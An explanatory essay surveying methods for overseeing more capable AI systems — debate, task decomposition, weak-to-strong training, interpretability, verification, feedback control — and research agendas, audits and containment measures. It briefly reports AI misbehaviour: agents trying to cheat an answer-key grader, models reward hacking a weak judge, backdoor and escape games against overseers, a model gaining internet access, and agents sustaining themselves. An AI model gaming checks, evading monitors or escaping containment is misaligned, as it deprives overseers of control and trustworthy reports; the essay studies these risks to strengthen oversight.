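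Checking work is often easier than doing it. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still check a finished one in a minute. But people can't check an economic policy as quickly, because its errors may take years to show. Researchers have proposed helping overseers judge such work, reading an AI system's internal state, proving facts about what the system will do, and correcting it continuously while it runs.

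### Debate

Scalable oversight covers methods by which weaker supervisors judge the work of stronger systems. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*, two AI systems argue in front of a judge:

1. Both systems see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, including objections to what the other has said.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
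4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

After training, the system can answer questions without holding a debate.

One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to split her count, and says 15 are between 1 and 50 and 11 are between 51 and 100. Bob replies that the second figure is wrong, so Alice splits that one too. After at most seven halvings they disagree about a single number, perhaps 91, and the judge only has to check that 91 is 7 × 13. For primes up to a billion, 30 halvings are enough. The judge never counts the primes, but Alice can't win with a false total if Bob plays well.

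Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. A judge who can only check a proposed answer can solve problems in the class NP. With debate and perfect play, the same judge can solve problems in PSPACE, which covers every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They call this an analogy, since human judges make mistakes and nobody expects training to produce perfect play. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should therefore focus on learning. The judge's time is less of an obstacle, because *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of parts of a debate the judge must look at can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the problem's size.

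The method depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the example, Bob had to know which half of the range contained the false count. If neither system could count primes, Alice could give a long argument containing a mistake, and Bob could be sure it was wrong without being able to say where. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. In a newer version, prover-estimator debate, the second system estimates how likely each step is to be true and doesn't have to find the mistake. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an honest debater can then win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one, if the argument meets certain stability assumptions.

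### Experiments with debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people, who judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. When Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Groups of judges whose votes were weighted by confidence did best, at 65.3%.

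These gains are real but modest. Random guessing would score 50%, so about half of the rise from 41.3% could come from misinformed people merely becoming unsure. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not statistically significant.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposed solutions to programming and logic problems, another criticised them, and a weaker model judged whether they were correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise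 its objections without checking them. Judges did as well with one critique as with several rounds of argument. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on debate, developers could measure whether the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

Debate may be more useful for training a model than for checking a finished one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge worked alone, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, because the model was learning to convince the judge. When the same model also acted as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

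| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the right answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first method and the last. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. Most tasks where developers would want debate have no answer key, so developers couldn't tell when to stop training. But the result depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic learned to win nearly every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to mislead the judge unless developers restrict them. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because a judge can check each step.

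### Splitting a task into parts

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose building up the supervisor's ability gradually:

1. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer alone and divides it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current AI model answer the smaller questions, and the person combines their answers.
3. The model trains on the combined answers until it can produce similar ones directly.
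4. The person uses the improved model to tackle harder questions in the same way.

To find the biggest risks in a hundred-page design, for example, the person might ask about each component and then about how the components interact, so nobody has to read the whole document. To save time, a second model learns to imitate how the person divides questions and combines answers.

Christiano and colleagues tested this on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a question, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for ordinary training. But a hand-written program divided the questions, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether people could divide real problems.

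Small errors can also add up. Splitting every question into ten smaller ones, five levels deep, produces 100,000 questions. Even if each answer is right 99.99% of the time, the chance that all are right is less than 0.01%, so the method needs ways to catch errors before they spread. Some work, such as the long debugging tasks that METR uses, may not divide at all.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

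A weak supervisor might not need to be right every time if the stronger system already knows what the supervisor is trying to teach. Burns and colleagues tested this with a small model in the role of the human:

1. They trained the small model on a task and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
2. They trained a much larger model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how good it could be.

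They scored the result by the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student 75% and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. The PGR was roughly that when a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4 to do language tasks. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised it to nearly 0.8. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, which is closer to the task the method is meant for.

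A student can outdo its teacher because random errors are hard to learn. If a teacher mislabels one film review in five at random, the student can still learn to tell praise from criticism, but if the teacher always mislabels sarcastic reviews, the student may learn to do the same. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive a similar limit mathematically, in which the student improves at first and then levels off at a point that depends on the teacher's bias. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes how to reduce the damage by learning from a model's internal activity which of the teacher's labels to trust.

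In April 2026 Anthropic had AI agents work on the problem. Two researchers had spent a week improving earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on new tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for code. But Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that applying a top-performing method to training Claude Sonnet 4 produced an improvement of only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew.

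The agents succeeded partly because they could submit unlimited attempts to a program that held the right answers. They also tried to cheat, and the researchers disqualified the attempts that involved cheating. People overseeing a superhuman system would have no such answer key. Burns and colleagues identify two further differences. Their larger model was trained on a great deal of text by competent people, so the right answers may have been easy to draw out, but no text would demonstrate superhuman knowledge. A future model may also predict human mistakes well enough to reproduce them, when its supervisors want it to correct them.

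### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to calculate how much more capable than its overseer a system can be before oversight fails. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, a system trying to defeat the Guard. Each model has a general Elo rating, taken from a public ranking of chatbots, and a separate rating for how well it plays each role. They assume that a model below some level of general ability can't play a role, that its rating in that role then rises linearly with general ability, and that the rating stops rising once the model plays perfectly.

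They fitted this pattern to four games. In Mafia, a group tries to identify the one player secretly working against it. In Debate, a judge picks the right side. In Backdoor Code, a Guard looks for a fault that another model has hidden in a program. In Wargames, a Guard tries to stop an AI from escaping in a story told by a third model. The table gives their estimates for a Houdini whose general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's.

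| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate looks best, but it is barely above the 50% a judge would achieve by guessing. The trend in Debate is more encouraging, since stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. In Backdoor Code, however, stronger attackers gained more than stronger Guards.

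These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose that ratings in the game rise one for one with general ratings, and that the Guard has a 400-point advantage against a Houdini of equal general ability. A Guard that directly oversees a system 800 points stronger is 400 points behind in the game and has a 9% chance of success. If the gap is split into four steps of 200 points, each Guard is 200 points ahead. Each step then succeeds 76% of the time, and all four succeed 33% of the time (0.76⁴). Too many steps reduce the chance of success, which falls to 27% with eight. If neither side has an advantage at equal ability, one step is best.

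The model treats the steps as independent, although a mistake in training one overseer could make the next mistake more likely. Researchers also told the Houdinis to be adversaries, and an AI that plays at escaping in a story may differ a great deal from one that is trying to escape. A 400-point gap on a chatbot ranking may mean little for systems beyond anything in the ranking. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts, but the framework identifies what an overseer would want to know, including how quickly each side improves and which has the advantage when they are equally capable. It also shows that repeated oversight is demanding, since a 90% chance of overseeing each new generation of models successfully gives only a 48% chance of seven successes in a row.

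Leading developers may not yet be using such protocols in production. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of one doing so.

### Reading a model's internal state

With all these methods, overseers judge what a system writes or does. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside the network, could give them information that the output doesn't. An overseer who can't tell whether an answer is right might still learn whether the model represents it as right, or whether it represents its situation as a test.

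As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers record the activations for many examples they have already labeled, such as true and false statements, and look for a weighted sum of the numbers that separates the two groups. They can then apply this weighted sum, called a probe, to new text to estimate which group it belongs to. The "toxic persona" that OpenAI found in 2025 was broadly this kind of pattern in a model's activations.

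Access to a model's internals can help people find a problem they haven't been told about. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. But the successful teams also searched the training data, so interpretability doesn't fully explain their success.

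Probes usually need labels, which are difficult to supply for questions that no person can answer. One method that Anthropic's agents developed in 2026 partly avoids this problem when judging which of two chatbot replies is better. It searches the stronger model's activations for a direction that gives opposite readings when the two replies swap places, which requires no labels. Wen and colleagues report a PGR of 0.93 for the full method. But such a probe can only sort the examples into two groups, without determining which group is "better". The agents chose the assignment that agreed with the weak teacher most of the time. If the teacher had been wrong more often than right, as people might be about some superhuman work, the probe would have tended to pick the worse reply.

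A probe can show that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. The lack of a signal proves even less, since the model may represent the idea in a way nobody has looked for. Training a model until its readings look good is also risky, because this can change the readings without changing the behaviour they were meant to track. Researchers can't yet examine a large model's internals and work out what it will do. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) write in *Controllable AI* that inspection can rarely predict or certify the behaviour of the layers, because they have too many dimensions and interact in too complicated a way. As of 2026, interpretability can give an overseer useful clues, some of which experiments can confirm, but it can't show that a model has no dangerous aim.

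### What a proof guarantees

Verification can work across a much larger difference in ability, because checking a proof takes no insight. A proof checker is a small program that tests whether each step follows from earlier ones. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI system writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the system has to try again. A person can rely on a proof that nobody understands if the checker is sound and the person understands the statement being proved.

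Understanding that statement is hard because it requires noticing what the statement leaves out. Suppose the specification for a sorting program says only that every number in the output must be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, so it must also say that the output contains the same numbers as the input. Experts know what to include for a sorting program, but nobody could be sure that the list of requirements for an agent that runs a company was complete. A proof also depends on its assumptions about the world, as the 2015 research priorities pointed out.

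The main obstacle to formal verification used to be the labor of writing proofs. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel with roughly 9,000 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

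The two achievements aren't directly comparable. The seL4 proof establishes that the code does what a detailed specification requires. The new proofs cover narrower properties, such as that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. But the new proofs suggest that AI can greatly reduce the labour of proving things about code, which is one of the main things AI agents produce.

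Proving an agent safe is harder than proving properties of ordinary code, for reasons that would remain even if proofs took less work. "Harm" lacks the exact definition that "memory error" has. An agent also acts on people, markets and other agents, whose behaviour isn't documented the way a processor's is. And a neural network has no counterpart to the small parts that programmers can write with proofs in mind. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. Leading models have billions of weights or more, and nobody knows how to express "gives honest advice" as a property of those weights.

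### World models, specifications and verifiers

Researchers can check what the network proposes to do instead of proving anything about the network itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes a family of designs with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may establish that a bad outcome is impossible, or only that its probability is below some limit.

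For example, an AI system might control the gates of a dam. The water stands at 40 metres, the top of the dam is at 50 metres, and according to the world model rain can raise the level by at most two metres a day. The specification is that water never goes over the top. If the system proposes to keep the gates closed for four days, the verifier calculates a worst case of 48 metres and approves the plan. If it proposes six days, the worst case is 52 metres and the verifier rejects the plan. The result doesn't depend on how capable the system is, how it came up with the plan or what its goals are.

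The approval would be worthless if rain could raise the level by three metres a day, since four days of such rain would bring the water to 52 metres. The specification might also omit a danger. For example, opening every gate at once keeps the water below the top of the dam but could flood a town downstream.

Engineers understand rivers well enough to fix both problems. They have no comparable model of how a population will react to a persuasive argument, or of everything a new molecule might do in the body. They can make a world model more cautious by allowing for more possibilities, but the verifier will then reject more plans that would have been useful. Guaranteed-safe designs therefore suit a superhuman system with a narrow job, such as managing a power grid, much better than one with authority to do almost anything. This restriction may be acceptable because many of the benefits people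 hope for from AI come from narrow jobs.

Where proof isn't feasible, a statistical guarantee may be possible. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines cautious agents with conformal prediction, which uses past cases to set a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen level. Such guarantees normally assume that new cases resemble the old ones, an assumption that also limits what can be inferred from tests.

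### Proving that a successor is safe

A system that designs its own successor could in principle verify it first. The 2015 research priorities named Gödel's incompleteness theorem as an obstacle. Martin Löb's related theorem from 1955 shows the difficulty more directly.

Suppose that a system reasons within a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic. It wants to build a successor that also reasons within T. The successor will open a valve only if it finds a proof in T that opening the valve is safe. To approve this design in advance, the first system needs to prove:

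If T proves that opening the valve is safe, then opening the valve is safe.

According to Löb's theorem, T can prove this sentence only if it can already prove that opening the valve is safe, even though the sentence looks obvious to anyone who trusts T. The first system would therefore have to settle the question itself, although the successor was meant to settle such questions. Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency is the special case in which a contradiction replaces the statement about the valve.

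The first system could use a stronger set of axioms than its successor, including an axiom that T is reliable. It could then approve the successor, but the successor would have to give its own successor a still weaker set. Each generation could prove less than the one before, which is the opposite of what people expect from self-improvement.

The obstacle applies to blanket trust in another system's reasoning. A system can still prove particular facts about its successor's code, such as that it has no memory errors. The successor could also send each of its proofs back for checking before it acts, though it would then have less authority. People trust ordinary mathematics without having proved it consistent, and an AI system might trust its successor for similar reasons, such as a good record. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues showed how a program could assign probabilities to mathematical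 statements and, in a limited sense, trust its own future judgements. This weakens the obstacle, but it provides a degree of confidence rather than proof.

### Feedback control

Engineers controlled jet engines and chemical plants before they could describe them completely. They measured a few important quantities and corrected them continuously. Amo Alonso and Pavone propose doing the same with generative models. Retraining is too slow, they argue, because no training process can list every situation in which a model will have to behave well. They describe a running model as four processes, each nested inside the next:

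| Process | One step | How people can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The model takes account of one more fragment of text | By designing how information from earlier fragments carries forward |
| Depth | One layer passes its activations to the next | By adjusting the activations |
| Generation | The model adds to or refines its output | By influencing the choice of the next piece |
| Interaction | The model acts and the world responds | By giving it a new prompt or correction |

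The controller for the depth process uses a probe as its sensor. Suppose, unrealistically, that a layer has only two activations, x and y, and that a probe measures hostility as 3x + 4y. If both activations are 1, the reading is 7. If the highest acceptable reading is 2, the controller makes the smallest change to the activations that lowers the reading to 2, subtracting 0.6 from x and 0.8 from y. It does nothing if the reading is already acceptable. In one experiment, this method made text from the language model Llama-3-8B less negative while keeping it natural. In another, it slowed a simulated robot without making it fail more often.

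The interaction process is the hardest to control because its loop runs through the outside world. In the inner processes, a controller can read the model's state and change it directly. At the interaction level, it can only send a message and observe some feature of the reply. It can't read or set the state of the world or predict how the world will respond, and by the time it receives an action to assess, all the inner processes have finished. Amo Alonso and Pavone compare the controller's position to that of a person trying to keep an increasingly autonomous agent within limits that nobody fully specified. They think control at this level should be the last line of defence.

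Researchers also ask whether a prompt can produce the wanted behaviour at all. They can estimate this by trying many sequences of prompts and recording the results. With ten categories of behaviour, about 104 attempts are enough to find, with 95% confidence, every category that turns up in at least 5% of attempts. When researchers asked the small model Gemma3-4B to make its text more or less formal, five rounds of correction let them reach barely half of the possible range of formality. The method helps show what a user can't easily get a model to do, but it gives much weaker assurance that nobody can make the model do something dangerous. A prompt that only one person in a million would think of would almost certainly be missed in 104 attempts.

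The proposal is at an early stage. Each of its controllers works on one process independently of the others, and nobody has combined them. Most of the demonstrations concern simple features such as tone or speed, which people can measure even if they are less capable than the model.

### What each approach assumes about the gap

All four approaches reduce what the overseer has to be able to do, but they reduce it in different ways.

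| Approach | What the overseer must still be able to do | What gets harder as the system becomes more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Judge a small step or a single disputed claim | The decisive step may be beyond the judge, and errors in judgement give the system more to exploit |
| Interpretability | Recognise what a pattern inside the model means | The model may use concepts that people don't have |
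| Verification | State what is safe and describe the relevant part of the world | The system may find effects that the description omits |
| Feedback control | Measure the behaviour that matters and correct it in time | More happens between measurements, and more of it outside the model |

Scalable oversight depends most directly on the size of the capability gap between overseer and system, which is why Engels and colleagues divide a large gap into smaller ones. A proof remains valid however capable the system is, but a proof checker can't help people decide what to include in the specification. Interpretability and feedback control fall between these two, since both can work on a system far more capable than its overseers, provided that what they need to measure is simple.

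The approaches can also make up for each other's weaknesses. The specification for the dam is short enough for an ordinary person to read, even if the software that runs the gates is not. Two AI systems could debate whether the specification leaves anything out, and one might object that it omits the town downstream. A judge could understand that objection without knowing how the software works. Debate would help less with a specification for a system that designs new medicines, because the missing requirement might concern a biological process that no judge has heard of.

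## Research priorities and limits on autonomy

Researchers have more ideas for keeping AI under control than they have time or money to pursue, so several groups have tried to agree on priorities. Their lists mostly assume that companies will keep building increasingly autonomous agents. Some researchers would instead limit the agents' autonomy until someone has shown how to control them.

### How agendas rank the work

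The broadest attempt to set research priorities began in April 2025, when more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from universities and leading AI developers, met in Singapore. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) divides technical safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems that are already running. Tegmark and colleagues argue that competitors can share much of this work, as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety.

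A second meeting in May 2026 led to an update that July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). It adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which the 2025 version covered in a subsection on control. Resilience is a society's ability to cope with failures and misuse that nobody prevented, for example by patching software quickly and reporting incidents. Casper and Mindermann made the change because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone isn't enough.

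They also emphasise AI that undermines control, because testers were already struggling with models that recognise tests or exploit loopholes in them. Developers had also begun to use AI to supervise other AI, so people may not understand the supervision. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it. The companion report was written partly for commercial reasons, since companies hesitate to adopt agents they don't trust.

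Casper and Mindermann would assess the risk of losing control by testing whether a system has the abilities it would need to escape control, such as evading oversight or acquiring money and computing power, and by studying how often and why it uses them. They call such assessment "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". In their view, present systems can't yet cause full loss of control, and experiments on shutdown resistance and self-copying provide early evidence about single components of the risk. They also consider people who release highly autonomous agents on purpose. Some agents already earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and scientists fear that such agents could become something like an invasive species online. Research on accidental misalignment would do little to address deliberate releases, because the person who releases such an agent wants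 it to run without supervision.

Casper and Mindermann warn that scalable oversight methods, which help weak supervisors train stronger systems, could also help companies build systems that people can't monitor. They therefore caution against "safetywashing", or justifying work as safety research when it brings no net gain in safety. They also point out that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems that do the overseeing.

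The Singapore documents record points of agreement among researchers but don't rank them. The 2026 version names priorities in seven policy areas, from child safety to biological weapons, without suggesting how to divide a budget among them. It also excludes research on policy, so it doesn't address whether companies should slow down. Casper and Mindermann say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Better incentives to use those methods would have helped more in those cases than new research.

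In a 2025 survey, Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of research for importance and tractability. Forecasting how capabilities emerge ranked first, and six of the top ten areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities. There were about twice as many areas as specialists, so small differences in rank mean little. Counting tractability also favours work that researchers already know how to do. An area that scores 5 for importance and 2 for tractability ranks below one that scores 4 for both, even if safety depends on solving the first, as may be the case with corrigibility.

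In May 2026 Li and colleagues argued that controllability should be a research goal in its own right, separate from alignment. The two goals can favour different systems. Suppose agent A makes a harmful mistake in one of every 1,000 tasks but always stops when told to. Agent B makes one in every 10,000 tasks but ignores a tenth of orders to stop. If people notice every mistake in time, A does no harm, while B does harm in one task in 100,000. If they notice only half, A does harm in one task in 2,000 and B in about one in 18,000. A is safer only if people notice more than about 99% of mistakes in time, so the benefit of controllability depends on how well people can supervise.

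### METR's three questions

Outsiders can't tell how well a company supervises its own agents without access to the company. METR tested a way of finding out in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October 2026 METR published a fuller proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It asks developers to help answer three questions about the AI they use internally:

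- What do incidents inside the company show about the models' alignment, and could training be hiding evidence of something worse?
- Could the company's agents do serious harm without anyone catching them?
- How much is AI speeding up the growth of capabilities?

The first question is difficult because developers train models not to repeat bad behaviour. If a company records 100 incidents in one month and 10 in the next, its models may be behaving better, or they may be misbehaving in ways its monitors miss. An investigator could look for the answer in versions of the model saved during training, but outsiders don't normally see these. In November OpenAI agreed to let METR examine such versions from its largest reinforcement learning run so far.

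The third question affects how long answers to the other two remain useful. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate for Anthropic was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. At the central estimate, capabilities advance as much during a one-year safety project as they used to in two years. At the ends of the range, they advance as much as they used to in about 16 months or three years. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

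Outside assessors can also disagree with a company about whether its models have crossed a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The value of an assessment depends largely on what assessors may see and publish. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends that evaluators work inside companies continuously, with access like an employee's, and report in detail at least every three months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised such access the same month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements that OpenAI signed with METR and three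 other organisations in November, but finds that they fall short of Altman's promise. One of the three, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

Access won't be enough if nobody knows what to measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies' safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. METR has to develop its standards while it does the audit, unlike financial auditors, who can check a company's books against existing accounting standards.

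### AI that predicts but doesn't act

Some researchers would rather avoid building systems that need this much supervision. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without having goals or acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain observations. The other would answer questions by weighing those theories and report how uncertain each answer was.

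Casper and Mindermann list such a system as a possible guardrail for agents. Suppose an agent at a water company proposes a change to how the company treats its water. The predictor assigns a 90% weight to a theory on which the change has a 0.1% chance of making people ill, and a 10% weight to a theory on which the chance is 20%. The overall risk is about 2.1% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%), so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the change. An agent that relied only on the more likely theory would have put the risk at 0.1% and gone ahead.

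People can easily turn a predictor into an agent. Someone could ask it which action would most likely raise a company's profits, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. A short program could automate these steps, and together the program and predictor would be an agent even if the predictor had no goals. A non-agentic design removes the danger of a system with aims of its own, but it doesn't stop people from supplying the aims. Preventing that would take rules about who may use the predictor and how.

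Companies also want agents, because an agent that does a job is worth more to them than a system that only gives advice. The guardrail partly addresses this, since a company could keep its agents and add a predictor to check them. But if the guardrail wrongly blocked 2% of harmless steps, and the errors were independent, it would interrupt about 64% of 50-step tasks at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The company would then be tempted to relax the limit. A guardrail for a superhuman agent would also have to foresee the effects of actions that people can't assess. Nobody has yet built a predictor that good or shown that it would remain free of goals.

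### Keeping the three properties apart

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes a wider restriction, under which developers would not build systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at least until people know how to control them. Developers could still make powerful systems that lack one of the three, such as a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He proposes legal caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, and stricter liability for developers whose systems combine all three.

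This would preserve many of the benefits people want from AI, but the boundary is hard to maintain. Leading models are already general and highly intelligent, so autonomy is the main property left to restrict, and an operator can grant a model more authority in minutes. The ability to work unaided for days is easier to regulate, because developers create much of it through expensive training. A cap on computing power would limit that training, but it would become less effective as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a system that needed nine times the legal limit would fit within it after two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and other countries would have to do the same.

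### Granting authority in steps

A milder approach is to give an agent more authority only as it proves reliable. A company might first let an agent read customers' complaints, then draft refunds for a person to approve, then issue small refunds alone, and finally handle large ones, checking the agent's record before each new step. People treat new employees and learner drivers in much the same way, and any company can adopt this approach without waiting for a law or treaty.

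An agent's good record at one step may not predict how well it will do at the next. An agent that has only drafted refunds, for example, has never been able to send money to the wrong person. Its record may also be too short. If an agent handles 100 cases a day and its developer replaces the underlying model every three months, it completes about 9,000 cases with each model. Even if all of them go well, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of only about one in 3,000, and the company has to start again with the new model.

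Companies could run the old model for longer or test the new one on recorded cases, though recorded cases don't change in response to what the agent does. Competitors who skip steps will also have their agents working sooner. Granting authority in steps is therefore most reliable for frequent tasks where people can quickly spot mistakes and reverse them. It protects much less against rare, irreversible failures.

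### OpenAI's pauses and halt system

OpenAI took some of these precautions in 2026. Axios reported that on 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that it now runs its most advanced training without live internet access and uses its strongest models to continually test the containment. A model must also pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release, which is a form of stepwise authority for whole models.

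A central system can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. At the 10 to 100 times human speed that Amodei expects of powerful AI, a system could do up to almost an hour of human work in those 35 seconds. Even simple software can do a lot of damage in under an hour. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes.

| What is running | What it gets through in 35 seconds |
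|---|---|
| A system working at 10 times human speed | About 6 minutes of human work |
| A system working at 100 times human speed | About 58 minutes of human work |
| 1,200 agents, as in the Hugging Face incident | About 12 hours of work between them |
| The agents' message board in that incident | About 4 messages, at 10,000 a day |
| Knight Capital's software | About $6 million in losses |

For most of what agents do now, 35 seconds is fast enough, though it would be too slow for trading. Stopping a model's output also doesn't recall emails it has sent or halt programs it has started elsewhere. The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order, and in the Hugging Face incident the alert came more than a week late. An instant halt system would have made almost no difference to that delay. Verma (2026) similarly argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that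 companies quickly tightened containment after the summer's incidents, but their ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do.

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants. Unlike a list of test results, a safety case lets a critic see which claims the conclusion depends on. Apollo Research will examine four claims about OpenAI's models: that training gave them no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that the models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim supports the two before it, because a clean record in tests and internal use would be much weaker evidence if a model could hide its reasoning.

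### Research first or research alongside

Nearly everyone in this debate wants more research on control. They disagree about whether companies should keep developing more capable systems in the meantime.

The argument for doing both at once is that researchers learn most from the systems they are trying to control. An unplanned experiment showed how 1,200 agents behave when they can exchange messages, and theorists could hardly have predicted the details. More capable AI can also help with the research, as Anthropic's agents did with weak-to-strong training. Delay can also do harm, for example by keeping useful AI out of hospitals.

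This case depends on safety research keeping pace with capability research. Suppose that, without AI's help, researchers would need six years to learn how to control a dangerous capability that was eight years away. If AI doubles the speed of both safety and capability research, the solution arrives after three years, one year before the capability. But if AI doubles the speed of capability research and makes safety research only 1.3 times as fast, the solution arrives after about 4.6 years, which is too late. There is some reason to expect such a gap, since AI has advanced fastest on problems where a program can check the answer, and many questions about control can't be checked that way.

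People who want research first think no one should race to build superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre leads, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Their best argument is that learning from failure works only if people survive the failure and can correct it. But without settled methods for measuring the risk, scientists might never agree that superintelligence was safe to build. Supporters of a ban can accept that result, but people who expect great benefits from superintelligence will see it as a permanent ban.

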